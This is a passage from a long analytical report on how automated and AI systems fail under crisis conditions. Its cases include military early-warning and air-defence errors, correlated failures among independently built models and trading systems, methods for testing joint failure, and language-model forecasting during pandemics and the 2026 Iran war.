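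Most of this account comes from Petrov's own interviews. It is also unclear how close the alarm came to causing a war, since Soviet policy was probably to retaliate only once an attack was under way. But the human check depended partly on luck, because Petrov was covering for a sick colleague, and he told the BBC 30 years later that his fellow officers would have reported the alarm as a real attack, as Sweeney recounts.

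The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the next year, and engineers later changed the software to filter out such reflections. Forden and colleagues add that Russia later collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that could mislead the system. Its designers did not have those data when the system entered service.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar and software to identify threats and can fire largely automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operating rules, displays and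 software seemed poorly matched to the war.

Automatic operation made sense for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the month in which Patriot engaged those nine missiles. If *f* is the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft on any one flight, *n* the number of friendly flights and *m* the number of enemy missiles engaged, then

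share of engagements that hit friends = *fn* / (*fn* + *m*)

Two losses in 41,000 flights make *f* about 0.005%, and the share is 2/11, or 18%. In a war with 4,100 friendly flights and 900 enemy missiles, the same *f* would give a share of about 0.02%. An error rate that hardly matters in one war can be unacceptable in another, even if every aircraft and missile looks the same to the radar in both. Only the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles differs, so this is a mild input shift.

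The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the Tornado, which found problems well beyond the software. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have focused on those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

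The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, Central Command found that the transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed on both points but listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the training and the rules. Repairing the transponder would have left most of these factors in place for the next aircraft with a fault.

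Petrov could compare the warning with ground radar and with what he knew about nuclear strategy. The Patriot crew had less time and almost no outside information, so keeping a person in charge gave the Tornado little protection.

### Recognition software in Ukraine

In Ukraine, machine learning helps people and drones recognise military equipment and helps drones navigate. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that recognition software has about half the range in combat that it has in ideal conditions, though its combat range is more than three times that of earlier versions. CSIS also found that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times as likely to succeed. Software can therefore lose much of its performance in combat and still be better than the human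 control it replaces.

CSIS credits AI with seeing through camouflage that can fool people. But Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Both could be right, since software might find more targets than a tired soldier and still miss most of them.

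The clearest published scores are for Maven, a US military system that uses AI to analyse imagery and other intelligence. The Kyiv Independent, citing figures Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. Developers first used Maven in the deserts of earlier American wars, so snow may have been rare in its training data. But snow also makes vehicles harder for anyone to see, and the 84% is not a score for snowy images, so the figures don't show whether Maven's disadvantage compared with people grew in snow. They are also two years old, and the models and their training data have changed since.

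CSIS says recognition models need continuous updates with real battlefield data because enemies keep changing how they hide. There are few reliable public figures on how quickly teams make those updates. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), Stepanenko described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy AI drones, so much of this evidence concerns early versions.

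### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. Many people suspected an AI error because the US military was using Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

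The public evidence points instead to old data. The military believed the site was a naval base. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings in the rush to supply targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people who needed it because the military's systems were not connected. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

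Other reports have also blamed excessive reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and no reliable public source has established that an AI system misidentified the school. A recognition model that worked perfectly could still have passed on the old label if nobody gave it new images of the site.

AI may have contributed by speeding up the work. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month, an average of about 430 a day. To illustrate with invented staffing numbers, 20 reviewers each working 12 hours a day would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets on the first day, compared with 33 minutes at the average pace. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that such short reviews make mistakes inevitable.

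A slower, entirely human process would not necessarily have been safe. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts less of the blame on people and cites the case as evidence that flaws in how militaries develop software lead to accidents.

### Does the danger pass after the first days?

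One argument against worrying about brittleness in war is that fighting produces the data that peacetime lacks. The longer range of Ukraine's recognition software supports this. The American general Christopher Donahue called the war "our laboratory". If developers can retrain quickly, the most dangerous time is the start of a war, before they have any combat data.

Whether retraining keeps up depends on how often the enemy changes its methods. Suppose that a model is wrong 10% of the time when up to date and 40% of the time after each enemy change, until developers retrain it *d* days later. If the enemy makes a change every *T* days and *d* is no longer than *T*, then

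average error = 10% + 30% × *d*/*T*

If retraining takes a week and the enemy makes a change every ten weeks, the model's average error is 13%. The error rises to 25% if the enemy makes a change every two weeks, and the model never recovers if the changes come every week. A long war therefore helps only the side that can retrain faster than its opponent adapts.

Retraining also requires someone to find out which answers were wrong, and an army that does not check could keep the same errors however often it retrains. A vehicle the software missed may not appear in any record. After a strike, analysts would normally review all the relevant intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab, although a separate investigation was under way. Cohen also reports that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have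 helped commanders avoid further mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

Even fast learning comes too late for some decisions. The first day in Iran had far more strikes than an average day, and a false nuclear alarm might allow no second attempt. The system's performance before it has any wartime data matters most for these decisions.

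### What military tests cover

After the losses in Iraq, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said in 2005 that evaluating Patriot at the battalion level required simulators loaded with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Such simulators address the problem of proportions, but testers still have to guess what is realistic. They should therefore try several mixes, including one with many friendly aircraft and very few missiles.

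Live flights alone could not have provided enough evidence that Patriot was safe for friendly aircraft. It shot down about one per 20,500 flights. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate was lower would have taken about 61,500 flights without a loss, 1.5 times as many as were flown in the whole war.

Tests also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and said it was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting fix. It also found that air defence systems did not share information as commanders assumed, a weakness that testing a single battery could miss.

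Outside analysts want scrutiny to start earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness is a design problem that operators cannot fix once a system is in service, and that the military should certify systems before awarding contracts. Lewis says armies rarely request features that would help prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

Certification before purchase could catch a fixed weakness such as Patriot's broad criteria. It would reveal less about a model that developers retrain every few weeks, because each new version might fail in different conditions. An army could test every update against both old and new conditions, but the extra testing adds to *d*, the time during which the enemy's latest change still works.

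## Checking whether separately built systems fail together

A hospital could buy a second admissions model from another company as a safeguard, but this helps only if the second model tends to be right when the first is wrong. A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause makes several separate systems fail at once. A crisis can be that cause, even if the systems share no code.

### Two good records and one bad day

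Suppose that 1% of days are crisis days, and that each of two systems fails on 0.1% of ordinary days and 50% of crisis days. Each then fails on about 0.6% of all days. If their failures were independent across all days, both would fail on the same day 0.6% × 0.6% = 0.0036% of the time, or about one day in 28,000. But both systems fail much more often in a crisis. Even if their failures are independent of each other within a crisis, both fail on 1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25% of days, or one in 400, which is about 70 times as often.

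Neither system influences the other in this example. Multiplying the failure rates gives the right answer on ordinary days and again on crisis days, but not for a mixture of the two. Once one system has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 42%, because the first failure is strong evidence of a crisis. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two systems' error rates under the conditions of the moment, then

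joint failure rate = mean *e*₁ × mean *e*₂ + Cov(*e*₁, *e*₂)

The covariance is positive when both systems are more likely to fail under the same conditions. It is negative when one tends to be reliable where the other is likely to fail, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Adding a third system of the same kind would only halve the rate at which all of them fail, to 0.125% of days, whereas it would cut the rate 167-fold if their failures were independent. If a shared gap in the training data made every system fail in the same half of crises, all of them would fail on 0.5% of days, however many the hospital bought. The hospital could not foresee this from logs of ordinary days, because joint failures on those days are as rare as they would be if the systems failed independently.

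### What separate systems can share

| What they share | How two admissions models could fail together |
|---|---|
| Training records | Both learn the same coding mistakes |
| A gap in those records | Neither has data from a 40°C day, so both forecast too few patients |
| A supplier or network | Both companies rent the same language model or data centre |
| Human helpers | Both send more doubtful cases to the same senior nurse at once |
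| Reactions to each other | Two hospitals' models each divert ambulances to the other hospital |

The same heat knocked out both data centres at Guy's and St Thomas', and San Francisco's driverless cars overloaded the same helpers. Shared suppliers are harder to spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a small number of general-purpose models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when many financial firms build on the same few models, no single firm can see the shared dependency or remove it with its own controls. A buyer can at least ask each supplier which models, data centres and data feeds its product relies on.

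### Programs written independently

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

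Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes, such as forgetting one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests.

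The experiment is relevant to crises because each test represented an unusual radar event. The researchers estimated that a million such events might correspond to 20 years of use. But they studied only one short program and did not conclude that voting is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They used 23 language models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different tools did little to prevent shared failures, as 87 of 158 pairs of failure-prone programs from different tools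 failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed an average of 387 of the million tests, while groups of three that voted failed an average of 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, but no group failed more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made and left the shared ones. If the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed less than one test.

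### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

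A vote among models can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always produce that answer.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all models fail on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of only about 2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

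Whether the models failed together also depended on the form of the question. For each of 79 science questions, at least one model chose the right option from a list. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, no model correctly answered 10 of them. Lucky guesses can hide joint failure in multiple-choice tests, and an AI system seldom has a list of options to choose from in an emergency.

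A high correlation between models' errors does not prove that the models share a flaw. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 10% chance would be counted as making identical errors whenever it happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but those figures come from other research.

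Using models from different companies seems to reduce shared failures only modestly. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, found a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them. It estimated that all 17 together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities. It found correlations of about 0.65 on its more robust measures, and models from the same family were no more alike than others. Combining different models can still help when they are similarly accurate. In one of Chen's tests, three such models beat three attempts by the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

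### Weather models with the same training data

The AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested were all trained on ERA5. The researchers recorded whether each model's two-day forecast broke the local record, and found that the results were positively correlated across models. They concluded that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because of biases learned from shared data. The correlation alone is weak evidence of shared errors, since accurate forecasts would also agree. Better evidence is that all three main models underestimated record heat, perhaps partly because training usually rewards forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes.

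Comparing GraphCast with FuXi therefore gives a hospital little protection against a forecast that is too cool. A physics-based ensemble is a more independent check. However, most AI models take their starting state from a physics-based system, so an error in that state could make both forecasts wrong.

### Market panics

Trading models can also fail together by reacting to one another. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds reported record losses, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value. The losses fell mainly on funds that used statistical models to buy some shares and bet against others, a strategy meant to protect them from market-wide movements.

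Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, probably because of trouble in unrelated markets. Those sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then sold to limit their losses and moved prices further. The funds' strategies rebounded sharply on 10 August, as one would expect if forced selling had caused the losses. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated portfolios using five standard measures of share value and momentum. They call their explanation speculative. The funds' models were simpler than today's AI.

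A small calculation shows how such selling grows. If every £1 of sales forces other funds to sell a further £*k*, then

total sales = first sale / (1 − *k*), when *k* is below 1

The total is twice the first sale at *k* = 0.5 and five times the first sale at *k* = 0.8. If *k* is 1 or more, selling continues until outside buyers step in or the funds have nothing left to sell. *k* rises with the number of funds that hold the same shares and with how much they have borrowed. A backtest of a single fund takes past prices as given, so it leaves out this effect.

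In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading volume created a feedback loop between trading systems. According to the official American inquiry, one investor's algorithm was set to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. Prices steadied after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

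Funds seldom disclose their positions, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether machine learning funds sold together in March 2020, or in April 2025, when new American tariffs sent share prices down. There is a little more evidence on banks' models. The banks that reported harm to their models in the Bank of England's 2020 survey had probably all suffered the same economic shock.

Central banks now treat herding by AI as a serious risk. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents trained in similar ways on similar data could amplify volatility, The Next Web reported. The Bank's simulations will focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Risks from AI are likely to increase, potentially rapidly, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy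 Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has been less specific. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a possible disorderly market correction and of risks from the most advanced AI models. In October the FSB issued 12 sound practices for financial institutions, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. Institutions cannot determine *k* through good internal practice alone, because it depends on what the others hold.

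*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much more capital AI agents need when their failures are linked. A single agent needs $2,245 to cover all but the worst 1% of losses. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because good results for some offset bad results for others. If all 256 share one underlying model, each needs about five times as much as an independent agent in the group. This increase depends on how strongly the simulation links their failures.

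There is also evidence against herding, since some models trade against the crowd. They buy shares that have just fallen and sell those that have just risen, which steadies prices. Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy of this kind and found that it made money before and after the week of 6 August 2007 but lost money during it. Versions that held their positions for longer did better even in that week. They infer that short-term traders using such strategies began to withdraw on 8 August and that this deepened the losses. These traders may therefore steady prices during an ordinary dip but stop trading during a panic.

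In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, language models in a trading game followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their private information. The models could still be induced to herd when told to maximise profit. But even agents that ignore one another might sell together if they share a model and read the same news, which is closer to what Breeden fears.

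### How to test for joint failure

A buyer should run all the candidate systems on the same stress cases and record which cases each one fails, because total scores cannot reveal overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's current model fails on 40 of 200 stress cases and the hospital is considering two possible backups:

| Backup | Its own failures | Failures shared with the current model | Shared failures expected by chance |
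|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Model C | 70 | 16 | 14 |

If model B failed independently of the main model, the two would be expected to share 40 × 50/200 = 10 failures, and chance would rarely produce more than about 15. Model C is less accurate than model B but is the better backup, because it fails together with the main model on only 8% of cases, compared with 15% for model B. If the hospital calls in extra staff whenever either the main model or its backup raises an alarm, it will miss only the cases that both miss, but it will also respond to false alarms from either model.

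*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure of overlap that adjusts for accuracy, which can help when systems differ widely in accuracy. The buyer should also look at the joint failure rate, because it can be high even when the overlap is no larger than chance. In the first example, the two systems' failures within a crisis overlapped exactly as chance predicts, and they still failed together on a quarter of crisis days.

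With three or more systems, the tester has to count the cases that all of them fail, because the failure rates of pairs do not determine how often the whole group fails. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of emergency. If system A fails in kinds 1 and 2, B in 1 and 3, and C in 1 and 4, all three fail in kind 1. If C fails in 2 and 3 instead, all three never fail together. In both cases, each system fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time. Chen uses the same mathematical fact to show that correlations between pairs do not determine the group's failure rate either.

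The hospital can then test experienced staff or a simple rule on the cases that both models got wrong. If the staff or the rule also get them wrong, the cases may be too hard for anyone to predict. If they get them right, the models probably share a flaw, and a different kind of fallback would help more than a third model.

If separately built systems never fail together in 300 independent stress cases, the rule of three implies only that their joint failure rate is probably below 1%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

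Testing on stored cases also leaves out the data feeds, suppliers and people the models share. To check these, the hospital can disconnect the patient-records feed during a drill, run both models at once and send all their doubtful cases to the nurse who would be on duty. For trading models, the tester has to include the effect of each model's sales on the prices the others receive, as a stress test of a whole banking system would.

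## Choosing between narrow predictive models and general reasoning models

A hospital whose two admissions models fail on the same cases could look for a different kind of backup, such as a large language model. A narrow predictive model has no information about a crisis beyond its inputs. A general reasoning model can read that the government has closed the schools, draw on accounts of past epidemics, infer what is likely to follow and estimate its uncertainty. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds that language models could combine text on thousands of topics and revise a forecast as soon as news arrives.

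Language models, like narrow predictive models, are trained on past data, and they may apply familiar rules after those rules have changed. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that their explanations can be fluent even when their probabilities are poor. They are also harder to validate on past crises than narrow models are.

### Retraining a model or telling it the news

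France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020. Its main electricity supplier, EDF, forecasts demand with a model that adds up separate curves for temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, EDF researchers Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) fitted such a model to data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.4% from September until mid-March and 4.8% in the first month of lockdown, when it kept overestimating demand.

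None of the model's inputs recorded the lockdown, so it could adapt only by learning from its own errors. The researchers attached a multiplier to each curve and updated the multipliers as new data arrived, using a method called a Kalman filter. With a single multiplier θ for the whole forecast, the update is

new θ = old θ + *g* × (actual demand / unadjusted forecast − old θ)

The gain *g* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the filter's estimate of the old multiplier is more uncertain. Suppose θ starts at 1 and demand drops to 90% of the unadjusted forecast. With a gain of 0.1, θ falls to 0.99 after one day, and the next forecast is 10% too high. With a gain of 0.9, θ falls to 0.91, and the next forecast is 1% too high.

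To account for the lockdown, the researchers set the uncertainty in the filter's multipliers very high on 16 March. This cut the first month's error from 3.7% to 2.7%. They chose the date with hindsight, because behaviour had changed a day before the lockdown officially began.

A filter cannot help on the first day of a lockdown because it has no errors to learn from. Italy had locked down a week before France, so the team measured how an Italian model's coefficients had changed and applied those changes, rescaled, to the French model. Over the first two days, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unadjusted model and 2,674 MW for the filter. The adjustment later made the forecasts worse because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April to early June, the adjusted model's error was 6.1%, about twice that of the unadjusted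 model.

The rule of thumb of treating every day as a Saturday gave an error of 6.1% in the first month, worse than the unadjusted model. But adding that forecast to a weighted blend of the others cut the blend's error from 3.0% to 2.5%, because the Saturday forecast was too low when the others were too high.

A language model can take in the same kind of information from its prompt, with no retraining. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ElecLoad*, describe a system that reads recent electricity demand alongside weather alerts, news and event schedules. It works in four steps:

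1. Judge which events will affect demand, when, and whether their effects add up or cancel out.
2. If the effects change during the forecast period, split the period at those points.
3. Forecast each part separately.
4. Check the parts against the events and revise any that do not fit.

Its developers report that it beat other methods in most of their tests. On the first day of a lockdown, such a system could lower its forecast before demand data showed a fall. An order closing businesses would indicate the direction of the change but not how many megawatts those businesses use, so the model would have to estimate the size of the change from precedents, much as the EDF team did with Italy and Saturdays.

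### Pretrained models for numerical series

A time-series foundation model falls between a narrow predictive model and a general reasoning model. Developers train it on a large collection of numerical series from many fields, and it then forecasts a new series from that series' recent history without refitting, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains. The newest ones can also use outside variables, such as temperature, without refitting. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests whether their forecasts stay accurate when those variables take values the model has not seen.

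Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three families of these models on forecasting New Zealand's economic growth one quarter ahead. The best family, Moirai, was more accurate than simpler methods during the pandemic but much less accurate than it had been before. The largest Moirai model's average error on national growth rose from 0.15 percentage points in 2017–2019 to 2.54 in 2020–2022. Repeating the last known figure gave an error of 6.42 points in the pandemic years, but with only 12 quarters to compare, chance could explain the gap between the two. After the shock had passed, another model, TimeGPT, had an error nearly three times as large as that from repeating the last figure.

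These are old versions. Moirai came out in 2024, so its training data may have included other series from the pandemic, which would have made the test easier than a new crisis.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) reports that pretrained disease-forecasting models often adapt too slowly after a change in government policy because they extrapolate the old pattern. Giving one such model the date of the change improved its forecasts without retraining, especially when the forecast period spanned the change. Like the French result, this shows that a numerical model can benefit greatly from one fact missing from its data.

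### Why old crises make bad tests

The training data of a language model trained in 2025 includes how the 2020 lockdowns turned out, so a backtest on them measures memory as well as reasoning, a problem called *contamination*. Telling the model to pretend not to know the outcome does not reliably prevent this, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). Web searches can also reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that slightly outscored expert human forecasters on questions that had already resolved, although 1.65% of its search results leaked later information.

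Comparing two versions of the same model can partly correct for its memory of a crisis. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) gives a model different personas and asks each about the 2021 surge in inflation. If the personas would forecast *a* and *b* without that memory, and memory shifts both forecasts by the same amount *m*, the difference between them is (*a* + *m*) − (*b* + *m*) = *a* − *b*, which memory doesn't affect. The comparison can show whether a persona's life experience affects its forecast, but not whether the model would have predicted the surge.

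The better remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench does this continuously, which Epoch AI notes removes the risk of contamination. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

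The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for questions the two groups did not share. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, though the firm sells superforecasters' services. Dominus (2026) raises a more serious problem in *The Copier Line*. Forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, and none of the 527 tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the crowd's estimate, but a hospital would have no such estimate for its own admissions.

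From January to April 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament that compared bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The best bots' combined forecast scored 1.25 points below the professionals' combined forecast, a gap that could be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. But nine of the ten professionals still had a higher total score than every bot.

Few of these questions were about crises. Typical ones were about how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to go public. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". Following that instruction helps a bot's average score, but it is a bad approach in the first week of a pandemic, when conditions change quickly.

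### Forecasting a war as it began

Li and colleagues came closer to testing models in a shock. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, around the start of the war with Iran, and gave language models only news published before each one. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had finished training before the war. The models answered 42 questions with an explanation and a probability.

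On 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli strikes, the models gave different probabilities that Washington would favour sanctions and diplomacy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave higher estimates because mediators had reported progress in talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a much lower one on the grounds that the military build-up had created its own momentum. Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors. The models' early forecasts were that the war would be contained quickly, but they shifted towards a longer conflict as news came in.

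The findings come mainly from reading the answers, and the study has no human or statistical forecasts for comparison. Later information may also have leaked past the time limits. An answer quoted for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Supreme Leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news improved language models' forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and to the latest reports. The models tested are now old, but rumours are plentiful in any crisis. Text does seem to make models' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. In *LEAF* (2026), forecasts given with more confidence were more accurate, but this link disappeared when the models had no reports of relevant events.

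### When rapid growth stops

The most worrying result concerns forecasts of things that grow faster and faster and then stop, as epidemics do. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model saw the start of a series and gave five percentiles for its future values, such as a level that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The researchers then checked whether models with better general test scores also made better forecasts. In the table, a positive correlation means that they did:

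| Series | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with sudden falls | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles before the vaccine, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

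More capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it further, which pushed their high-percentile forecasts far above the actual outcomes. The measles data are the strongest real-world evidence because they cover 1,339 state-level seasons, which the researchers did not select for sudden reversals. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because those growth trends were known to have broken. Influenza, which grows less explosively, did not show the effect.

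The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, doesn't reflect how far above a threshold a model's predictions extend. Suppose two models each give a 40% chance that weekly cases will exceed 2,000, but one puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 and the other at 50,000, a difference that matters to a hospital planning beds for a bad week. If 1,000 cases occur, both get the same Brier score on the 2,000 threshold. The standard penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, so the first model's penalty is 400 and the second's is 4,900.

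Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date raised the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39, though memory may explain part of this, since the models had probably read about the pandemic. Naming the subject did not improve the hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it followed the trend anyway and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

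The study compares only language models, so it does not show that a narrow model would have done better. Newer models have come out since. Still, a hospital should not assume that upgrading to a more capable model will improve its forecasts in an epidemic. A compartmental model like the one in CPAS has a turning point built in, because each infection leaves fewer people to infect.

Language models can also predict too little change. In one *LEAF* test on the long-term movements of medium-sized companies' shares, leading commercial models often did worse than random guessing because they predicted moderate changes when large ones were common.

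### Reasoning after the rules change

Crises often break familiar patterns, such as people using more electricity on Mondays than on Saturdays. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that models will have trouble when this happens because they learn from records of what happened, and those records never include what would have happened under different conditions.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested models on two kinds of question about short computer programs. For an intervention, the model must predict the new output when an input changes. For a counterfactual, the model sees the output of an earlier run and must infer that run's hidden conditions before it can say what a different input would have produced. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B, both well behind today's best, were nearly perfect on interventions in code but right less than half the time on counterfactuals. Estimating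 how many patients would have come last week without the lockdown is a counterfactual question.

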